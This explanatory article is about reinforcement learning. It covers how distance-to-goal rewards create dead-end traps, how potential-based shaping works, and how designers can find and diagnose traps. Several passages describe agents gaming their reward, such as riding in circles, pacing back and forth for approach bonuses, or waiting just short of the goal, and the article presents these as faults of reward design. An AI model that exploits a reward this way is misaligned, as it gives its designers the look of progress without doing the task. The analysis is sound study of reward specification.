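# Distance-to-goal rewards and the dead ends they create in navigation and manipulation

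## Goal-reaching tasks and why designers reward distance

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. In a goal-reaching task, success means arriving at a particular state, such as a robot being at a certain point in a building or a box being at a mark on a table. Designers often reward the agent for getting closer to the target, because closeness is easy to measure and gives some feedback long before the first success. A well-known fault of this practice is that when a wall, an obstacle or the robot's own mechanics make the real route longer than the straight line, the agent can settle at a place that is near the target but useless for reaching it.

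### The terms, with one robot

Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a printer on an office floor. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, here its position and heading. An *action* is something it can do next, such as rolling forward or turning. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. An *episode* runs from a starting position until the robot arrives or runs out of time. Each action brings a reward, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and an *optimal policy* is one for which no other policy has a higher expected return.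 Many algorithms also keep *Q-values*, estimates of the return that will follow a given action in a given state.

A policy that can only take a robot to one printer is of little use to someone who wants the robot in the kitchen. A *goal-conditioned policy* therefore takes both the current state and the goal as inputs when choosing actions. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) set out the usual form of the task in *Keeping Your Distance*. Each episode draws a start and a goal g, and it succeeds once the state s satisfies d(s, g) ≤ δ, where d is a distance function and δ is a tolerance, perhaps half a metre for the robot.

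### Sparse reward and distance reward

That success test already supplies a *sparse reward*, which is 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ and 0 otherwise. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from an on-step reward, which is the same non-zero amount for every transition. A common on-step choice is −1 per move until the agent arrives, which gives shorter routes a higher total reward but provides no more information about where the goal is.

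A sparse reward matches exactly what the designer wants, but it is hard to learn from. Until the robot first reaches the goal, every episode earns the same reward, so the learner has no basis for preferring one failed attempt to another. An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random, which covers ground slowly. In a bare corridor, a random walker typically gets about √n steps from its start after n moves, so a printer 100 steps away takes on the order of 10,000 moves to find. Side rooms lengthen the search, and most episodes end long before 10,000 moves.

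*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the difficulty in a toy task without geometry. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent gets −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. At n = 40 there are about a trillion patterns. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the task only up to n = 13. Andrychowicz and colleagues add that bonuses for visiting new states do not help, because the space is too large to search.

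A *distance reward* replaces the 0 for failure with a graded value. In the version that Trott and colleagues study, an episode that ends at the goal receives 1, and one that ends elsewhere receives −d(s, g). The learner can then prefer failed attempts that ended nearer the goal. This takes the designer almost no extra work, because the success test already defines d. Hand-built rewards can take far more work. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking project whose cost function had five terms, each needing careful weighting. Designers also give a distance reward at every step, or reward the change in distance from one step to the next, and these variants behave differently.

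### Two distances, and how a trap forms

The reward then depends on which distance d measures. *Straight-line distance* is the Euclidean distance between two positions, ignoring any obstacles between them. *Shortest-path distance*, also called geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest route that avoids the obstacles. The *detour ratio* is the shortest-path distance divided by the straight-line distance, and it equals 1 in an empty hall.

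The robot is one metre from a long, thin partition, the printer is one metre behind it on the other side, and the only gap is twelve metres along. The straight-line distance is 2 m and the shortest path is about 24 m, a detour ratio of 12. Moving up against the partition reduces the robot's straight-line distance to 1 m, but to go through the gap it must first let that distance grow to about 12 m. From the partition, any small change in behaviour, such as moving slightly left or back, lowers its reward. This is a *trap*, a place or behaviour other than the goal from which every small change lowers the distance reward, so that learning settles there.

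The spot at the partition is a *local optimum*, better than everything near it, and the printer is the *global optimum*, better than everything else. Trott and colleagues observe that their distance reward keeps the global optimum where the sparse reward had it, since nothing scores higher than arriving, but it can add local optima. They call a local optimum stable when continued training pulls the end points of every sufficiently similar policy towards it. In their two-dimensional maze, agents trained on the straight-line reward learned to run into a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five runs.

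How easily an agent escapes a dead end depends partly on what data it learns from. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so once the policy ends every episode at the partition, nearly all the agent's experience is of the partition. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from stored episodes that an older or different policy produced. This permits *hindsight relabelling*, the idea behind *Hindsight Experience Replay*, in which the algorithm learns from a failed episode by treating a state it reached as if it had been the goal. If a robot set out for the printer and ended at the coat rack, the algorithm can treat the episode as a successful attempt to reach the coat rack. With this addition, the deep Q-network solved the bit-flipping task up to n = 50, still using the sparse reward.

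### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*, and careless shaping changes the task. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example. A learner riding a bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, so a step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and then back gains 1 point in total, so without discounting, the learner earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes, had the same problem. They rewarded a learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

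Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. Choose any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies. In the discounted sum of F over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is zero wherever an episode terminates, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent cannot change its starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the true Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. The undiscounted case, γ = 1, also requires that every policy eventually reach an absorbing end state. They also proved that,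 unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best.

In the bicycle example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back subtracts 3. A step forward and then back now gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

To shape rewards with distance, the designer sets the potential Φ to minus the distance to the goal, perhaps scaled. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical steps) divided by 0.8, a fair estimate of the number of moves still needed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning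 Invariance* that the Manhattan distance equals the shortest-path distance here because the grid has no walls. No trap could therefore form in this best-known example of distance shaping.

With a wall across the grid, the theorem still holds, but the potential becomes a poor guide. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning and related methods, shaping with Φ has the same effect as raising the initial Q-values by Φ and giving no shaping reward, provided the agent chooses its actions by comparing Q-values within a state. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each place. A good guess reduces the experience the agent needs, but if the guess rates the near side of a wall above the doorway, the agent has to correct it through experience. Wiewiora warns that initial values set too low can make the time to find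 a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task.

### The older form of the problem: potential fields

Roboticists met these traps before reinforcement learning researchers did. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, steered a robot arm with an artificial force field. The goal attracts the arm with a force proportional to the distance between them. Each obstacle repels the arm, with a potential that rises without limit at the obstacle's surface and vanishes beyond a set range. The arm follows the sum of these forces and needs no planned path, which made the method fast enough to control an industrial arm in real time among moving obstacles. Khatib also noted that in a cluttered space attraction and repulsion can balance, bringing the arm to a stable rest short of its goal, because the method uses only local information about the surroundings.

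*Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) lists traps first among the problems inherent to the approach and gives the inside of a U-shaped obstacle as the typical case. Koren and Borenstein had built a potential field controller for a mobile robot called CARMEL. Rules of thumb for escaping traps tended to produce poor routes, so they had the robot call a global path planner when it detected a trap. They later gave up potential fields altogether, though oscillation at speed seems to have influenced that decision at least as much as the traps did.

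Another response was to build a field without traps. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, constructed *navigation functions*: smooth functions with a single minimum, at the goal, and the same maximal value on every obstacle surface. One version, as Lang and Rimon (2026), in *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, write it, is

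φ = g / (g^k + β)^(1/k),

where g is the squared straight-line distance to the goal, β is a product of terms that each reach zero at one obstacle or at the outer wall, and k is a tuning exponent. At the goal g = 0, so φ = 0. On any surface β = 0, so φ = 1. With a suitable k, the other flat points are all saddles, places where the ground is level but falls away on some side, so that a slight nudge frees the robot. Saddles are why the guarantee covers "almost all" starting positions, and no smooth controller that stays fixed over time can do better, according to Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*.

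Building a navigation function requires detailed knowledge of the obstacles. The original construction covers ball-shaped rooms with ball-shaped obstacles. Rimon and Koditschek extended it to much more complicated shapes by warping them into balls, but they assumed perfect knowledge of every obstacle, which they called unrealistic. Lang and Rimon, who handle spheres and cylinders directly, still describe the warping as computationally demanding and specific to each environment, and ordinary buildings fit the ball model badly because they have beams and columns. Shortest-path distance has the same advantage as a navigation function, since some move reduces it from any place with a route to the goal. It also requires the designer to know where the walls are or to have the agent find out.

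### A wrong reward and a hard one

A robot in a force field moves downhill and stops where the slope ends. A learning agent maximises the return of a whole episode, so it can move away from the goal for twelve metres, provided it has experienced what lies beyond the gap. Whether the route through the gap then earns a higher return depends on the reward.

Some distance rewards are maximized by the wrong behavior. The circling bicycle is an example, because even a perfect learner with unlimited experience would circle. Other distance rewards are maximized by the right behavior but are hard to learn from. In the partition example, the reward of Trott and colleagues gives −1 to an episode that ends against the wall and +1 to one that ends at the printer. This ranking is correct, but the agent stays at the wall because everything it tries nearby earns less.

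Khabibullaev and Dandekar built two rewards from the same straight-line distance. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in a line of wall on one task and of lava on the other. When they gave a bonus for every approach and no penalty for retreat, none of 20 runs learned either task. When they used the distance as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged, agents did learn, but on the lava task they learned no faster than with the sparse reward alone. A shortest-path potential sped up learning on that task, with success averaged over training of 0.84, compared with 0.45 for the straight-line potential and 0.56 for the sparse reward. The grids were small, with ten runs per condition, and three of the ten shortest-path runs on the wall task never learned when the agent had a narrower view.

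Before training, a designer can often tell which fault is present by comparing the return of the stuck behaviour with that of a successful trip. If the stuck behaviour has the higher return, the reward has to change. If the successful trip does, the reward can stay as it is, and the designer has to get the agent through the gap often enough to learn from it.

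## Finding where a distance reward will trap an agent

Most traps under a straight-line reward come from the layout of the environment, so a designer with a map can look for them before training. A short program can list every place where all available moves increase the straight-line distance to the goal, and estimate how hard each will be to leave.

### The check, worked on one corridor

In this example, a corridor folds back on itself. The lower passage runs along y = 0 from x = 0 to x = 10, and the upper passage runs along y = 2 over the same stretch. A wall separates them, and they join only at x = 10. The agent starts at (4, 0) and the goal is at (0, 2). The shortest route goes 6 units right, 2 up and 10 left, for a total of 18 units.

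1. Cover the free space with a grid and link each cell to the cells the agent can reach in one move. Test every link against the walls, since a coarse grid can otherwise connect two cells through a thin partition. With cells one unit apart, the corridor has 23 of them.
2. Compute the straight-line distance and the shortest-path distance from each cell to the goal. A search that spreads outwards from the goal along the links gives the shortest-path distance for all cells in one pass.
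3. Mark each cell, other than the goal, whose straight-line distance is lower than that of all its neighbours. Treat adjoining cells with equal distances as one cell. The corridor has a single trap, at (0, 0), which is 2 units from the goal. Its only neighbour, (1, 0), is 2.24 units from the goal.
4. Measure the trap's *basin*. This is the set of cells from which an agent ends in the trap if it always moves to the neighbour with the lowest straight-line distance. Here the basin is the whole lower passage, 11 of the 23 cells, and it includes the start.
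5. Measure the *climb*, the smallest rise in straight-line distance that the agent must accept to get from the trap to somewhere nearer the goal. To find it, admit cells in order of increasing straight-line distance until a chain of admitted cells connects the trap to a cell nearer the goal. The last cell admitted is the top of the climb. In the corridor this is the far corner, (10, 0), at a distance of 10.20, so the climb is 8.20.
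6. Compute the detour ratio at the start and at the trap. The start has a ratio of about 4 and the trap a ratio of 11.

| Position | Units travelled from the start | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance | Detour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap (0, 0) | 4, in the wrong direction | 2.00 | 22 | 11.0 |
| Start (4, 0) | 0 | 4.47 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Far corner (10, 0) | 6 | 10.20 | 12 | 1.2 |
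| Start of the upper passage (10, 2) | 8 | 10.00 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Upper passage (2, 2) | 16 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Goal (0, 2) | 18 | 0 | 0 | – |

No point on the first 16 units of the route is nearer the goal than the trap is. If the reward depends only on where the episode ends, an agent that follows the route for 15 units and stops scores worse than one that ends in the dead end. The designer should compare the 16 units with how far the agent can travel within the episode's time limit. If it can travel only 15 units, the trap is the highest-scoring place it can reach, and no amount of exploration will help.

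Longer passages make the problem worse. Only the last 2 of the corridor's 22 units are closer to the goal than the trap is, and if the passages were 20 units long, it would be only the last 2 of 42. Trott and colleagues built U-shaped mazes of increasing length, and in the longest, nearly every point had a lower reward than the dead end.

The detour ratio is the quickest of these numbers to compute, and Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, uses it to screen out start and goal pairs whose shortest path is too close to a straight line. However, it does not reliably identify traps. A passage that spirals inwards to the goal can have a very high ratio and no trap, because the straight-line distance falls all the way along it. A panel 2 metres wide across the middle of a 100-metre run creates a trap with a detour ratio barely above 1, but the climb to get round it is only about one centimetre,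 and ordinary random variation in the agent's movements will carry it past. The climb and the basin are better guides to how serious a trap is. The basin also has to be compared with the places where episodes start. If half of the episodes start in the upper passage, the agent will see the goal early and often.

Researchers who study search algorithms have a related notion. *Real-time heuristic search* moves an agent while it is still planning, guided by an estimate h of the remaining cost. *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2014) defines a *heuristic depression* as a connected region D in which the estimates are too low compared with those at its border. For every state s in D and every neighbouring state s′ just outside it,

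h(s) < k(s, s′) + h(s′),

where k(s, s′) is the cost of the cheapest path from s to s′ that stays inside D until its last step. With straight-line distance as the estimate, the largest depression in the corridor covers 12 cells, which are the lower passage and the cell that joins it to the upper one. The joining cell is outside the basin, because moves that reduce the distance lead from there to the goal. Its estimate is still too low, at 10.05 for a remaining route of 11. The basin shows where following the distance leads the agent wrong, and the depression shows where the agent will have to correct its estimates. This second region matters for an agent that uses straight-line distance as a shaping potential, and so as its first guess at the value of each state.

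### Why learning settles in the trap

Suppose the agent's reward is minus its final straight-line distance to the goal, and its early episodes end scattered around the start. An episode that ends at x = 3 scores −3.61, and one that ends at x = 5 scores −5.39. *Policy-gradient* algorithms make the actions in better-than-average episodes more likely. Each batch of episodes therefore ends further left than the last, until most episodes end at the wall at x = 0.

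From then on, the agent can improve its score only by straying less. Close to the trap, the reward −√(x² + 4) is approximately −2 − x²/4, so the average reward is about −2 minus a quarter of the mean squared distance between the end positions and the wall. Each update reduces this scatter, which leaves the agent with less varied behaviour from which to learn something better.

Trott and colleagues offer a similar account for any layout. It uses the probability φ that an episode ends nearer the goal than another episode run with the same policy, start and goal. The policy can improve by making episodes with φ above one half more likely and the rest less likely, so training concentrates it on the episodes with the highest φ. In the corridor, those are the episodes that end at (0, 0), as long as no episode reaches the last 2 units of the upper passage. On a toy circular track with five-step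 episodes, they saw the distribution of end positions narrow to a peak at the local optimum.

A simple model shows how quickly a bias toward the end wall stops the agent from exploring. At each step, the agent moves one unit left or right along the lower passage, and it always moves right from the end wall. If left and right are equally likely, it needs 84 moves on average to first reach the far corner from the start. If it goes left 60% of the time, it needs about 600 moves, and at 80% it needs about 930,000. The corner is also the lowest-scoring point in the maze, so an episode that ends there will make the policy less likely to go that way again.

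### Documented cases

Jiang and Qin (2020) tested a layout much like the corridor in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*. The dead end was at most 10 moves from the start, and the goal was more than 80 moves away. They trained DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, with minus the distance to the goal as its reward. The agent went into the dead end and stayed there for the rest of training. With a sparse reward, the same algorithm kept exploring but also failed to solve the task. The closest it came to the goal was inside the dead end. Their own method, which replaces straight-line distance with a learned number of moves, also entered the dead end early in training but later found the way out.

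Algorithms that use no gradient can fall into the same trap. Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, put a pocket-shaped obstacle between the start and the exit of a maze. The agent received minus its Euclidean distance to the exit at every step, and 10,000 points for getting out. Their genetic algorithm kept the 20 best of about 50 neural networks in each generation and copied them with small random changes. A network that backs out of the pocket but doesn't go around it scores worse than one that stays inside, so the algorithm discards it, and a single random change has to produce the whole detour. The 10,000 points don't affect selection until a network earns them. Over 40 trials, the genetic algorithm did much worse with the distance reward than with an uninformative −1 per step in the same maze.

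Adding randomness to the agent's actions often fails to get it out of a trap. In *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2020) compared two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and SAC, in a point maze where the reward at each step was minus the Euclidean distance to the goal. SAC also receives a bonus for *entropy*, which means keeping its choice of actions random. A run that solves the maze scores about −24. TD3 scored −129 and SAC −126, and Pierrot and colleagues report that both converged to the same dead end. Based on the model above, this may be because random choices at each step mostly cancel out, whereas leaving a deep trap takes a long run of moves in one direction.

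The same study includes a task with no goal position. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, earns reward for forward speed, and three walls form a dead end directly in front of it. Rewarding forward speed is much like rewarding approach to a very distant goal, so the dead end is a trap here too. TD3 and SAC scored 1,131 and 1,075, while Pierrot and colleagues' method, which rewards a population of policies for visiting different places, scored 1,540.

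In *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* (2019), a maze with a penalty for distance from the goal gave a similar result. The experimenters trained four policies one after another, each on 3 million samples, and rewarded the later ones for behaving differently from the earlier ones. The first policy usually ran straight into the wall. In one sequence, the second policy found a way round, the third failed somewhere else, and the fourth reached the goal by another route. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) traces one such maze to Lehman and Stanley, who used it to motivate novelty search, a method that rewards new behaviour instead of progress.

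An agent can still reach the goal when the map contains a trap. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) re-examines a task in which the agent must go round a wall and receives a large penalty for hitting it. Earlier researchers had argued that two evolutionary methods would get stuck there, but PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, learned to go round the wall without extra help.

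In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) likewise found that ordinary agents could solve three standard point mazes, including a U-shaped one, given enough training. They then designed a G-shaped maze in which the agent starts close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, and rewarded it for the change in its Euclidean distance to the goal. Ordinary agents stayed at zero success over 10 runs. A hierarchical agent, in which a controller chooses among several lower-level policies and decides how long each runs, reached about 70% success. Four of these policies were rewarded for moving in a fixed direction (left, right, up or down), so the controller could keep the agent moving away from the goal for many steps. A hierarchical agent without these extra rewards also stayed at zero.

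The comparison between the U-shaped and G-shaped mazes does not isolate the effect of layout, because Henaff and colleagues also fixed the agent and goal positions in the G-shaped maze, while the standard mazes reset them in each episode. Varied starting positions can place an agent beyond the trap and let it learn the last part of the route first. This is another reason to count how many episodes start inside the basin.

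### Signs during training

The map also shows what to expect from a trapped run. In the corridor, the average final distance should fall from about 4.5 to 2 and then level off, while the success rate stays at zero. If the average distance levels off at a value that the check gave for a marked cell, the agent is probably in that cell. If the agent is instead failing to find a sparse reward, its average distance does not fall steadily and its end positions remain spread out.

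A falling distance with no success can also mean that the success test is too strict and the agent is stopping just short of the goal. Logging the shortest-path distance as well distinguishes this from a trap. Both distances are small when the agent stops just short, but when it enters the trap in the corridor, the shortest-path distance rises from 18 to 22 while the straight-line distance falls.

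The most direct way to find where a reward traps an agent is to plot where its episodes end. In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained SAC in point mazes with long dead-end branches, using a reward based on straight-line distance and episodes of 50 steps. As the mazes grew, the agent's normalised score fell to about 60 out of 100 and stayed there. An agent that often succeeds could get that score, but so could one that always stops partway, so they counted the final positions of the last 50 episodes of each run. They did the same for a second agent, which could end an episode early when its prospects looked poor compared with recent episodes. The second agent avoided several of the dead ends and reached the target area, and its score stayed nearly constant as the mazes grew.

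Because dead ends produce such clusters, it helps to run training several times and compare the failures. In Pierrot and colleagues' point maze, TD3, SAC and two other methods all finished with scores between −126 and −129, and the spread across runs of each method was 1 or less. Runs that fail for unrelated reasons would rarely have such similar scores. In a maze with several traps, though, different runs can get stuck in different places, so their scores may differ.

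Within an episode, a trapped agent keeps revisiting the same states. An agent that walks to the end of the lower passage and stays there for the rest of a 50-step episode visits 5 distinct cells, while a successful trip of 18 steps visits 19. The number of distinct cells visited per episode is easy to log and should fall as the agent settles into the dead end.

Another test is to run the *greedy* policy, which always takes the highest-rated action, and record the agent's path. The agent will often push against a wall or alternate between two neighbouring cells. If the environment is deterministic and the policy has no memory, an exact repeat of a state proves that the agent is in a loop, because it will choose the same action as before and follow the same path forever. A repeated position is not enough, because a robot that returns to the same spot with a different heading or speed may still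 go somewhere new.

### What the grid check misses

The check assumes a fixed map, but many environments change. A closing door can turn a passage into a dead end, and a trolley left at the far corner of the corridor would block the only route. If there are few such changes, the designer can repeat the check for each arrangement, such as with the door open and then closed. People and vehicles that move continuously are harder to handle this way, because whether a place is a trap depends on when the agent gets there.

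A grid of positions also leaves out how a vehicle moves. A car-like robot cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot. If L is the distance between its axles and δ is the largest steering angle of its front wheels, its smallest turning radius is L / tan δ. In a narrow space it may have to move forwards and backwards several times before it faces the exit. The grid would show an open route and no trap even where the vehicle can run out of room to turn.

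Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in simulation with stationary obstacles. They generated each dead end by driving a virtual car through a sequence of forward and reverse movements and building walls around the area it had covered, so a way out always existed. In 900 trials on unseen layouts, a policy trained with SAC escaped in 71.85% of cases. Hybrid A*, a planner that searches over headings as well as positions, escaped in only 7.2%. Xiong and Chen attribute its failures to a coarse grid and to the safety margin it adds around the vehicle, which together ruled out most of the movements that would have worked. A grid search that includes headings can therefore miss a drivable route, while one that ignores them can return a route the vehicle cannot drive. For car-like vehicles, the designer should include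 heading in each cell, link cells only by movements the vehicle can make, and repeat the check on a finer grid to see whether the result changes.

The learned policy still touched obstacles about five times per run on average. It also failed in the tightest spaces, where it sometimes turned the wrong way and ran out of room to manoeuvre.

Finally, some traps involve no wall. Trott and colleagues found one in a task where the agent has to copy a picture by switching pixels on. Its early, random attempts mostly increase the distance, so it learns to stop switching them on. Every useful action is available from the start, and a map of positions doesn't reveal the trap. To look for such traps, a designer can run an untrained policy and record the average change in distance after each type of action. If an action that the task requires usually increases the distance, the agent is likely to give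 it up before learning when to use it.

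## Choosing how the distance is paid out

How the reward is calculated from the distance to the goal determines whether staying in a dead end is a mistake or the best thing the agent can do. In the previous section's corridor, the dead end is 4 steps from the start in one direction, and the goal is 18 steps from the start in the other. The dead end is at distance 2 from the goal. Suppose the agent moves in unit steps, rewards are not discounted, and reaching the goal gives a bonus of 1 and ends the episode. With a limit of 40 steps, the returns are as follows.

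| What the agent receives | Return for staying in the trap | Return for the direct route to the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance, at every step | −82.7 | −110.7 | Stay in the trap |
| Minus the distance, at the end only | −2.0 | 1.0 | Reach the goal |
| The change in distance | 2.5 | 5.5 | Reach the goal |
| Only the positive changes | 2.5 | 11.2 | Pace back and forth, then enter the goal on the last step (22.2) |
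| Exact potential-based shaping | 4.5 | 5.5 | Reach the goal |

### Minus the distance at every step

This reward penalizes the agent for each step it spends far from the goal, so a long detour builds up a large penalty even when it succeeds. The 17 steps before the goal add up to a penalty of 111.7, which the bonus reduces to 110.7. Walking into the trap adds up to a penalty of 10.7, and each further step there adds 2. Entering the trap and staying there is therefore the optimal policy for any time limit of 54 steps or fewer. More exploration cannot help within those limits, because the trap would still be optimal for an agent that had found the route to the goal.

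The designer can allow more time or raise the bonus, but the amount needed depends on the map. With a 40-step limit, the bonus would have to exceed 29. An agent already in the trap gains by leaving only if it has at least 62 steps left. Discounting has much the same effect as a shorter time limit. At γ = 0.95, the discounted return is about −43 for staying in the trap forever and about −81 for the successful route, so no time limit is long enough.

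A reviewer of Trott and colleagues' paper raised this objection to the paper's claim that a distance reward keeps the global optimum, and suggested rewarding the change in distance at each step instead. But the claim holds for the reward the paper defines, which depends only on where the episode ends.

Rewarding closeness, so that all rewards are positive, creates a different problem. If the agent receives e^(−d) at every step, it earns 5.2 by spending 40 steps at the trap but only 1.6 by taking the direct route. A longer time limit now makes the trap more attractive. The agent can earn even more by waiting one step short of the goal and entering it at the last moment. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that earn reward for verified partial progress. If each step's reward equals the progress held so far, holding partial progress can earn more than progressing steadily to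 completion, by a margin that grows linearly with episode length. In the corridor, the problem largely disappears if arrival does not end the episode, because the agent can then collect the full reward at the goal for the remaining steps.

### Minus the distance at the end only

If the agent receives the distance reward only at the end of the episode, its distance from the goal along the way doesn't lower its score. Ending at the goal scores 1 and ending in the dead end scores −2, so reaching the goal is the best policy whenever the agent has time for the 18 steps. The dead end is still a trap, as the previous section showed, because stopping partway along the route scores no better than staying in it.

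This reward also discourages unreliable attempts. Suppose the agent sets out for the goal, succeeds with probability p, and otherwise runs out of time at the far corner, 10.2 units from the goal. Its expected score is p − 10.2(1 − p), which beats the trap's score of −2 only if p is above 73%. An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts scores better by going back to the trap. If slippery floors or moving obstacles keep the best achievable success rate below the threshold, going to the trap is the optimal policy. With a sparse reward, any chance of success would be worth taking.

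### The change in distance

Here the agent receives a reward of d(s) − d(s′) for a move from s to s′. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever the path. Episodes therefore rank exactly as they do when the agent receives its distance reward only at the end, and the 73% threshold still applies.

The agent gets feedback earlier, but in the corridor that feedback is misleading at first. The agent loses a total of 5.7 in reward over the first six steps of the route. Its running total turns positive at the fourteenth step and only at the seventeenth exceeds the 2.5 it would get from the trap.

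With discounting, the payments no longer add up so neatly. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points this out for an unrelated optimisation problem and recommends paying at the end or using a potential. A line of algebra gives the size of the error:

d(s) − d(s′) = [d(s) − γd(s′)] − (1 − γ)d(s′).

The part in brackets is exact potential-based shaping with potential −d, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The rest is a penalty at every step of (1 − γ) times the distance. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is the reward that made the trap optimal, scaled down to 1%. It does no harm in the corridor, where, given enough time, the route returns 4.3 and the trap 2.4. At γ = 0.95, the route returns 0.8 and the trap 2.3, so the trap is optimal again.

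### Only the positive changes

The penalty for retreat makes the detour unattractive. Removing the penalty frees the agent from the dead end but lets it collect reward almost anywhere without reaching the goal. The direct route then earns 11.2, while pacing between the starting cell and the next one earns 0.91 per round trip, or 18.3 in 40 steps. The best policy is to walk round to the upper passage, pace there, and enter the goal on the last step.

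*ViStep-RL* proves that no other formula of this kind avoids the problem. It calls a progress reward *loop-neutral* if it sums to zero over every sequence that returns to its starting level. A reward F(x, y) for moving from level x to level y is loop-neutral exactly when F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for some function h.

To see why, set h(x) = F(0, x). The rewards around the loop from 0 to x and back must add up to zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The same rule for the loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). A designer can therefore reward changes in the distance, in its square or in its square root, but must penalize a retreat by as much as the matching approach is rewarded.

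### Exact potential-based shaping

With Φ = −d and no discounting, potential-based shaping rewards the agent at every step except the last by the reduction in distance. The potential is set to zero at termination, so the last step adds whatever distance remains. In the corridor, every failed episode then totals 4.5, whether it ended in the trap or at the far corner, and every success totals 5.5. The 73% threshold disappears, and the best policy is the one most likely to succeed, just as with the sparse reward. The trap can still slow learning, because the potential is too high at the dead end.

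Researchers differ on whether running out of time counts as termination. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the time limit too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the time limit as an interruption and keep the ordinary potential, which leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) in the return of an episode of T steps. In their experiments, with γ = 0.99 and T = 324, the factor γ^T is only 0.04. In a 40-step episode it would be 0.67, enough to make the final position matter.

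Refunding the distance at the time limit can make the agent keep returning to wherever it was when time ran out. This happened in some of Müller and Kudenko's runs, where the refund was a large reward. An agent that does not observe the remaining time cannot tell that the time limit, rather than its location, triggered the reward.

### Scaling and shifting the potential

Multiplying a potential by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the best policy, but either can determine whether an agent learns within its training budget.

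Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the scale of the potential for Q-learning by requiring the first update to raise the estimate for reaching the goal and lower it for ending anywhere else. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the Q-values start at zero, all potentials must lie between 0 and 1. Using minus the raw distance as the potential breaks this rule, because it is negative everywhere except at the goal, so any ending, good or bad, gives a positive shaping reward.

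Small moves can also receive a reward with the wrong sign. With Φ = −d, a retreat of δ from distance d gives a reward of (1 − γ)d − γδ. At γ = 0.99 and 10 metres from the goal, this is positive for any retreat shorter than about 10 cm. A robot that moves 5 cm per step receives 0.15 for approaching and 0.05 for retreating. Approaching still gives a higher reward, but if the Q-values start at zero and the robot tries retreating first, it will tend to repeat the retreat. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially. With these potentials, the smallest step that is rewarded correctly can be the same everywhere.

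Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the reward for an ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and the reward for a terminating step by c. Müller and Kudenko use this shift to cancel any mismatch between the initial Q-values and the ordinary reward per step. They tested it on an empty grid with a sparse reward and initial Q-values of −1, 0 or 1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, runs with the matching shift either learned very quickly or became stuck on the refund at the time limit. The shift that cancelled this reward of −1 per step also gave the best policies for a deep Q-network in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

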